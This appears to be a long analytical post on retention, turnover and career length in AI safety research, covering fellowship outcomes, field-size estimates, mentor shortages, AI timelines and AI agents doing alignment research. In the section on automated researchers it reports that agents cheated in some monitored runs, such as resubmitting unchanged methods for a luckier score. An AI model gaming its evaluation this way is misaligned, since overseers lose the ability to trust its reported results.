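Suppose the average alumnus finished two years ago and 75% of alumni now work in the field. Perhaps a quarter never found a job in it and everyone else has stayed. Or perhaps everyone found a job, but about 13% of those remaining have left each year. If these patterns continued, 75% of alumni would still be in the field five years after finishing in the first case, but only 49% in the second. More jobs would help in the first case, while in the second people would need better reasons to stay.

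The fall from 80% to 75% between MATS's two most recent figures is hard to interpret for the same reason. The newer figure includes people who finished in 2025, some of whom may still have been looking for work, and the earlier alumni had had another year in which to leave. Separate figures for each cohort would show which mattered more. Clay says the LinkedIn data could show what share of fellows are still in AI safety after one, two and three years, but has not published those shares.

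### The size and growth of the field

The most detailed estimate of the field's size is *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, from September 2025. It listed 70 technical organisations and 45 others, such as policy institutes, and estimated how many people at each worked on AI safety, counting part-time work as a fraction of a full-time job.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
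| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Other, such as policy | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

The analysis itself gives a lower growth rate of 21% a year for technical staff, from a curve fitted to the years since 2010. But it has only one staff figure for each organisation and applies it to every year since the organisation was founded. For example, it counts Google DeepMind as having 30 safety staff from 2010 onwards. This overstates the field's early size and understates its growth. An earlier model by the same researcher, described in *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, put growth at 28%.

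The total is also uncertain. Apart Research, which runs short research events, appears twice in the technical list, once with 10 staff and once with 40. The list gives the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence 25 people, but a researcher there commented that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Another reader thought the undercount was larger, because many academics work on AI safety without belonging to an AI safety organisation. The count for AI companies is certainly out of date. The list gives Anthropic 40 people, but Anthropic reported in late 2026 that more than 35% of the fellows from its past cohorts had joined it to work full-time on AI safety. If most of its 200 fellows have finished, that is about 60 or 70 people from one programme. Even so, Olson (2026) estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might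 fit on one transatlantic flight.

These figures are hard to reconcile with what the fellowships report. If the field grew by 21% to 40% in the year after September 2025, it added about 230 to 440 jobs. If 10% of its staff also left, their departures would have created another 110 openings. That makes 340 to 550 openings for the 2,000 to 2,500 people whom Żurek expects to finish a programme in 2026, enough for 14% to 28% of them.

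Several things could explain the gap. Some people complete two programmes in a year and are counted twice, and many SPAR participants are part-time and may still be students. Independent researchers and doctoral students can count as working in the field without holding any of these jobs. The field may also be much larger, or growing much faster, than the estimate suggests. But the gap is wide enough that the retention rates of a few selective programmes are a poor guide to what happens to the average fellow.

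### A young field, whatever the exit rate

The formula used earlier for computer science can show how many alignment researchers would be new to the field because of growth alone. The table gives the share in their first five years.

| Growth per year | Nobody leaves | 10% leave each year | 30% leave each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 61% | 77% | 94% |
| 28% | 71% | 83% | 95% |
| 40% | 81% | 89% | 97% |

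Growth alone would therefore put between 61% and 81% of AI safety researchers in their first five years in the field. The real share is probably higher, because the formula assumes steady long-term growth, while the field grew slowly until about 2020 and quickly afterwards.

A field can consist mostly of new researchers because it is growing quickly or because people leave quickly. If a field grows 28% a year and 10% of its researchers leave each year, 83% of researchers are in their first five years. The share is also 83% in a field that doesn't grow and loses 30% of its researchers each year. Half of a cohort would have left after six to seven years in the first field and after about two years in the second.

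### How to build a survival curve for alignment

A cohort study would first have to decide which papers are about alignment. arXiv has no category for them, and the vocabulary has changed, so a search for today's terms would miss older work and make early researchers look like recent arrivals. The study could have experts label a sample of papers from every year, train a classifier on their labels, and check its errors separately for each period. It should also compare a narrow definition of alignment with a broad one. Training models on human feedback, for instance, began partly as alignment research but is now standard in building chatbots, so counting every paper on it would add thousands of authors who have never thought of themselves as alignment researchers.

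A study of how long people stay in alignment research would need to include forum posts as well as papers on arXiv and at the main machine-learning conferences. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, published work from a MATS fellowship on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with alignment researchers, before becoming head of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. A study limited to papers would miss this work. Some people post under pseudonyms, which researchers would need to link to names where the person has made the connection public. Many posts are commentary, so researchers would need to count only those that report research.

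The next step is to record the dates of each person's first alignment publication and first publication on any subject. An author's first alignment paper is often not the start of their scientific career. LASR Labs, for example, has taken engineers with a decade at Google and people with PhDs in chemistry or physics. Recording both dates would show whether experienced scientists stay longer than people who start their careers in alignment.

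Because the field is so young, it is harder to tell when someone has stopped publishing. Kwiek and Szymula waited for four years without a publication. With records that run to the end of 2026, that rule would only identify people who last published in 2022 or earlier. The technical field was then about half its 2025 size, so the rule would miss most of the people of interest. A two-year wait would include far more of them but would wrongly count some who were only between papers. Data on authors who started before 2020 could show how often people return after two years, and the study could use that rate to correct its count.

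Fellowships would also create many short careers in publication records. A LASR cohort of 16 people in four teams writes four papers, and some of the fellows may never publish another. Publication delays would make some of these careers look longer than they were. A fellow who finishes in April might post a preprint in June and present the work at a conference the next year, and so appear active in two calendar years after three months of research. Treating all versions of a paper as one and using the earliest date would remove most of this error.

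The largest error in estimates based on publication records would come from people who join AI companies. Suppose that 100 people publish their first alignment paper in the same year. Three years later, 50 are still publishing, 20 do unpublished alignment work at companies, 10 work in policy or run fellowships, and 20 have left. Publication records would put survival at 50%, although 80% are still in the field. Larsen's move into advocacy could also look like an exit. Unpublished work is common enough that the MATS Residency invites applications from people whose best research is confidential.

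This error could also create a false trend. If companies hire a larger share of each new cohort and publish less of those hires' work, later cohorts will appear to quit sooner even if the same share of them stays. To prevent this, a study would need the current job of everyone who seems to have quit, or of a random sample of them, and separate curves for how long people keep publishing and how long they keep working in the field.

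A study based on publications would also leave out everyone who never published. Anthropic reports that over 65% of its fellows have published work from the fellowship, so under 35% have not, although some of them may still be writing. Waaijer and colleagues solved a similar problem by starting from lists of doctorate recipients. A study of alignment researchers could start from each programme's complete list of fellows, including those who do not mention the fellowship on LinkedIn.

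The programmes also have the names of applicants they rejected. Thomas-Walters proposes comparing fellows who were only just accepted with applicants who narrowly missed a place, and checking 18 months later who works full-time on AI safety. The two groups should be similar at the start, so a later difference would show how much the fellowship contributed. One commenter objected that most of a programme's value may come from its few best fellows, who were never close to the cut-off. Small cohorts would also make differences hard to detect. If about 70% of participants worked in the field, a study with 120 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 17 percentage points. With 16 in each group, about the size of a LASR cohort, the difference would have to be 45 points for the same chance of detection, so the smaller programmes would need to pool their data.

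## Does the evidence from science apply to alignment?

The models of turnover predict the most harm where know-how is unwritten, few people share it and mentors are scarce. Alignment is a small field and short of mentors, so the number of people who stay only a few months gives some reason to worry. But the comparison with science only partly holds, because much of what alignment researchers know may go out of date before they leave, and AI agents already do some of the work that programmes recruit fellows to do.

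### What fits into three months

Some of the clearest criticism of short fellowships comes from people who run them. *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), by Ryan Kidd of MATS, explained a $25,000 donation to a fellowship that recruits experienced academics from outside computer science. At the time, MATS lasted ten weeks, with an optional four-month extension. Kidd thought that people who start new research agendas, whom MATS calls "Connectors", ideally need 12 to 24 months. MATS also chose fellows based on its mentors' preferences rather than the fellows' own ideas, so most were "Iterators", who develop existing agendas. Few people knew MATS better than Kidd, but Kidd was arguing for a donation to a different kind of programme and so had some reason to stress what MATS does not do.

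A short deadline also favours questions that an experiment can settle. The Dovetail fellowship, which works on theory, had produced no papers when its organiser wrote *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, because it had no results yet. The organiser thought comparable programmes got papers mainly from projects built around an experiment. One fellowship is weak evidence, and a theory project can fail as easily in two years as in three months. Critics of the fellowships also argue that fellows who must soon apply for an extension, a grant and a job will avoid questions that may take years.

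Much less is known about what happens to a project when its fellow leaves. *Retrospective PIBBSS Fellowship 2024* lists more structured support after the fellowship as one of the improvements the programme needed. Of the 647 people in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, 72 went on to another fellowship, and some of them probably had to drop one project to begin the next. Fellows could plausibly leave behind unmaintained code and abandoned research agendas, but nobody appears to have counted how many fellowship projects are still active a year later.

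The shortage of mentors has better support. For MATS, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. His report, reposted as *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, describes organisations that have money to hire but too few senior people to supervise. These organisations therefore look for researchers who need little supervision, which shuts out many people trained in fellowships. Some interviewees also found three months too short to tell whether a researcher could work independently or only did well under close supervision. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of posts on hiring, also reports that senior researchers are scarce and research managers especially hard to find. It relies partly on Teichman's interviews, so the two sources are not independent.

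Fast growth alone can make mentors scarce, so a shortage of mentors does not prove that people leave quickly. If newcomers need two years of mentoring and the field grows by 28% a year, the earlier mentoring formula gives 0.6 newcomers for each experienced researcher even if nobody ever leaves. The ratio rises to 1.0 if 10% of researchers leave each year and to 2.3 if 30% do. Better retention would reduce the shortage but would not eliminate it at this growth rate.

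Mentoring may also set research back less than the earlier estimate implies, because that estimate counts all of a mentor's time as lost research. Most mentors in the 2024 PIBBSS fellowship rated their mentoring as more useful than their typical work, and eight of nine said they were at least somewhat likely to want to mentor again. They were a small group of volunteers, so busier researchers might disagree.

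### What the fellowships give in return

A short fellowship lets people find out quickly whether they like the work. In *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, a former participant wrote that, at worst, someone discovers a dislike for one type of AI safety research. A person who leaves for that reason has lost three months instead of the years a doctoral student might lose. A fellowship also gives employers direct experience of working with someone before they commit to a permanent post. Teichman's interviewees trusted such experience, or the word of a colleague who had it, more than credentials, interviews or publications.

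Fellowships can also bring in ideas from other subjects. Kidd credited PIBBSS with supporting Adam Shai, who applied a theory called computational mechanics to the inner workings of AI models, and Gabriel Weil, who studied how civil liability law could apply to AI companies. Such researchers are closer to March's useful newcomers than recent graduates are, because they know how to do research but do not yet share the field's assumptions. But they were experienced academics, so their work is little evidence about juniors who leave after one project.

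A few fellowship projects can be followed further, and in each of them somebody with a longer commitment carried on the work or was in a position to do so:

- Nina Panickssery, whose prize-winning paper on steering language models came out of MATS, stayed in the field and now mentors other fellows.
- Shai's work grew into a research agenda with PIBBSS's support. Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS, called it a great example of what the programme could do, but noted that the ideas were already relatively mature.
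- Diogo Cruz and Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri offered a project through SPAR on whether AI agents understand their own situation. It continued an earlier project that they had supervised with different mentees.

In the SPAR project, the junior researchers changed while the mentors continued the same agenda, much as a professor does with successive doctoral students. Under this arrangement, turnover among fellows may do little harm, but the mentors become harder to replace. These examples are also successes, reported mostly by the programmes themselves, so they cannot show how many projects stopped.

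Another worry is that rapid recruitment will lower the field's standards. *AI safety undervalues founders* replies that the field can recruit widely and still set a high bar for grants and for advanced programmes such as MATS. That would keep weak applicants out of the later stages, but it would not reduce the mentors' workload, because the same experienced people are needed to judge research applications.

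### Know-how that goes out of date

Losing an expert matters less if the expertise was about to become useless. Some teams at leading AI companies told Teichman that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. That roughly matches a field where half of the existing know-how goes out of date every year, which leaves only an eighth after three years.

The earlier model of organisational forgetting can include this. Suppose that a share o of know-how goes out of date each year and that a share t of the rest disappears with the people who leave. The total yearly loss is then

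d = 1 − (1 − o)(1 − t),

and the long-run stock is again q/d. The table shows the effect of halving the losses from turnover in a field where new work adds ten units a year.

| Goes out of date each year | Long-run stock, 20% lost to turnover | Long-run stock, 10% lost to turnover | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42 | 69 | 66% |
| 20% | 28 | 36 | 29% |
| 50% | 17 | 18 | 9% |

Keeping people longer greatly increases the stock of knowledge in a slow-moving field such as mathematics, but hardly changes it in a field where half of what people know is out of date within a year. Alignment probably involves both kinds of knowledge. Knowing how to run experiments on last year's models quickly loses its value, but knowing which experiments are worth running, or how a convincing result can turn out to be wrong, should last much longer. That judgement is also harder to write down, so the field loses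 most when people who have had time to develop it leave.

Scientists who leave academia leave their papers behind, but AI companies publish less freely. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI began restricting what their staff could publish around 2022. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers for anything unflattering, and said this influenced which projects people were willing to take on.

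A fellow who joins such a company may keep using everything they learned, and the company's models may be safer for it, but researchers elsewhere lose access to the work. Someone who leaves a company may also be unable to take its methods along. Studies of science provide little evidence on either case because they mostly measure careers by publications. The inventors who lost a co-inventor are a better comparison, since most company inventors also do work that outsiders cannot see until a patent appears. In that study, the loss affected direct collaborators rather than the whole firm.

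### Is a long career worth planning for?

All of this assumes that there will be work for human researchers in ten years. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By their definition, this happens roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if the humans were the best in the world.

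Lifland and colleagues' largest piece of evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, and they extended several trends from there. In the simple extrapolations, AI becomes a superhuman researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

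If they are right, someone who starts a two-year training period now may finish too late to do much research. But a small chance of a long career can still justify training for one. Suppose a newcomer can either train for a year and then work at full productivity, or train for three months and then work at half productivity. Suppose also that there is a 70% chance that AI takes over all research after one year, and a 30% chance that this happens after ten years.

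| | Output in the first year | Output in the next nine years, if they happen | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year of training | 0 | 9 | 2.7 |
| Three months of training | 0.375 | 4.5 | 1.7 |

Longer training yields a full year more work, and still yields slightly more if the chance of an early takeover is 90%. But three months of training becomes the better choice once a year's work before the takeover is worth 3.6 times as much as a later year's work under the 70% forecast, or 1.2 times as much under the 90% forecast. Many people in alignment would accept a multiple of that size, because early work could affect whether the first automated researchers are safe. Lifland and colleagues write that companies are not on track to align such a system.

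Their forecast is also a shaky basis for planning a career. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up of this size by November 2026 was below 4% in the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts. They published the update quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, although they thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions. They also want the whole industry to pause, and if governments or companies made that happen, trained researchers would stay useful for longer.

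*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a 2025 forum post, argued that even if advanced AI arrives soon, a hopelessly incomplete research agenda can be useful, because researchers could give it to capable AI systems to continue. Without it, people would depend more on the AI's judgement about what to study. On this view, an agenda still has some value after its last human researcher leaves, provided somebody wrote it down clearly.

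Commenters disputed how valuable long-term research is. One guessed that short timelines make it about ten times less useful, because it takes time away from work on current systems, and warned that a flawed agenda could mislead the AI that inherits it. Another pointed out that somebody has to choose which agendas the AI systems work on, and may not choose those of researchers who lack credibility at the leading companies. That would put someone who has spent three months in the field at a disadvantage. The same commenter suggested postponing projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering easy, which would leave fellows without many of the projects that now suit them best.

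### AI agents as junior researchers

AI agents can already carry out one kind of alignment project from start to finish. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave them ten known faults of language models to reduce, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score on several tests. It then posted the result for the other agents and kept trying for up to 48 hours.

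The best methods reduced all ten faults, and the improvement carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, which counts as experienced in a field this young. They had up to eight hours to develop each idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average.

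Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, partly because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents also had many more attempts. Their score for each fault was the best of roughly 150 methods, against about four human ideas. If every idea were equally likely to be the best, the agents would still win 97% of the time on any one fault, and would win on all seven about 80% of the time. So the result does not show that the agents have better ideas than people do.

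The result does show that AI agents can produce and test many more ideas than people can. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130 in model fees, while Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 for one idea. A manager with a measurable problem and a fixed budget would have little reason to give the problem to a fellow first.

The experiment is also an extreme case of turnover. Each attempt began in a fresh session, and the agent knew about earlier attempts only from a file of notes, a shared forum and a ranking of results. Scores kept rising, even though this was like replacing every researcher with a newcomer after one experiment. But each new agent arrived fully trained, because it was the same model, and the tests quickly showed which methods worked. Human newcomers to alignment have neither advantage. Unlike March's recruits, the agents did not bring new perspectives.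 The variety of their ideas stayed flat or fell slightly, although that did not seem to matter for this kind of problem.

Much alignment research has no such tests. For example, nobody can yet score a plan for supervising a system more capable than its supervisors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI could produce convincing work on these questions with systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, even if no AI is trying to sabotage the research. Developers would then wrongly believe that their next model was safe. Cheating can occur even when the tests are clear. Chen and colleagues found it in 2.4% of the 1,601 runs they monitored, including cases where agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

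*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models judge research that has no clear test. Working alone, experienced safety researchers scored proposals written by an AI model, then discussed their disagreements with a partner and scored the proposals again. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers felt confident and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed on which proposal was better an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, plus or minus about ten points, and almost all the models were close enough to 50% that they may have been guessing.

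Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, getting 69% right. This implies that it got only about four right out of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Eighteen pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but choosing between two approaches to the same problem is a large part of what a mentor does for a junior.

The human advantage may be smaller than it looks. Agreement between researchers was only 53% before the discussion and filtering, so the test leaves out most of the cases that divide experts. It also measures which proposals researchers liked, and those may not be the ones that would have worked. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the model had used little computation and could not search the web.

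Research outside alignment suggests the same thing. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six language models the literature of four research areas up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with human papers published in 2026. The models found the right tasks and general methods but rarely the specific approaches that people later used. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. The AI ideas that no human paper shared did worst, so they were probably not opportunities that people had overlooked.

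AI may therefore make experienced people more valuable where judgement decides the outcome. Teichman's interviewees had seen this in engineering, where senior engineers noticed and corrected badly designed AI code, while junior ones often accepted code that somebody later had to rewrite. The interviewees expected less demand for junior technical work within two to five years. But experience seems to add little where a test can replace judgement. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the human ideas brought no improvement.

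Senior researchers have usually learned their judgement by doing junior work. If AI takes over that work, fewer people will have a reason to work where they could learn that judgement, and there could be fewer mentors just as more are needed. The studies of science did not have to consider this problem. In that case, fellowships might matter more as training than for the research they produce, which would be an argument for making them longer.

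### Ways to keep experience in the field

Extending a fellowship is the simplest way to keep people, and MATS has already done it. By 2025, when *Apply to MATS 8.0* appeared, MATS had lengthened its optional extension from four months to between six and 12, so the longest stays reached the lower end of the 12 to 24 months that Kidd thought ideal. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers 36 fellows in the older, shorter version. Three-quarters published something, even if only a forum post or code, and 57% of those had work accepted at a conference, or about 43% of the whole group. MATS had selected these fellows, so the extension may explain only part of these results.

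Each extension uses money and mentoring that could go to a newcomer. Suppose every fellow needs four weeks to get started. With 36 weeks of places, a programme can take three fellows for 12 weeks each and get 24 weeks of productive work, or keep one fellow for the whole time and get 32. But if one applicant in ten would become an outstanding researcher, the chance of admitting at least one is 27% with three fellows and only 10% with one. A programme can get some of the benefits of both approaches by admitting many people briefly and keeping a few. Some of Teichman's interviewees wanted to go further and run four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates but produce little research.

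Permanent research posts would do more for the shortage of mentors, since one person who stays for decades can train many who leave sooner. Universities offer few such posts, but the US National Cancer Institute's Research Specialist Award supports experienced scientists who work in research programmes led by others. The award shows that a funder can pay for long careers, but it doesn't show that having more of them helps a field advance faster.

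Alignment organisations could copy the idea more easily than universities, because many are companies or nonprofits with no tenure system. They could start with research managers, who according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* do not need to be great researchers. Money would not remove every obstacle, since Teichman found that some larger organisations could supervise more people but could not hire them because of internal limits on staff numbers.

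Naming a maintainer for each project would be cheaper. If a finished codebase needs two hours of work a week, one full-time engineer could look after 20 of them. The maintainer should be on the permanent staff, or the project will lose its owner again when the next fellowship ends. Good records would make the job easier, and they could be modeled on those kept by Chen and colleagues' agents. Before each experiment, an agent had to describe its reasoning, data and settings, and an automatic check rejected any description that left out a detail needed to repeat the work. Fellowships could require records like these before paying the last month's stipend.

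Longer grants would suit the few people who want to start their own agenda. At MATS's extension stipend, 18 months would cost about $138,000, as much as 12-week stipends for seven or eight fellows. Funding the wrong person would be expensive, and three months of supervised work is a poor basis for choosing. Teichman's interviewees suggested that every mentor should write a standard evaluation of each fellow's judgement and independence, which would give funders better evidence.

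Limits on temporary contracts look like the least promising of these options. When no permanent post is available, they can end careers that might have continued, as the German rule shows. A limit on the number of fellowships per person would have the same weakness. AI safety seems to have far fewer openings than people finishing programmes, so many people denied a second fellowship would have no job to move into.
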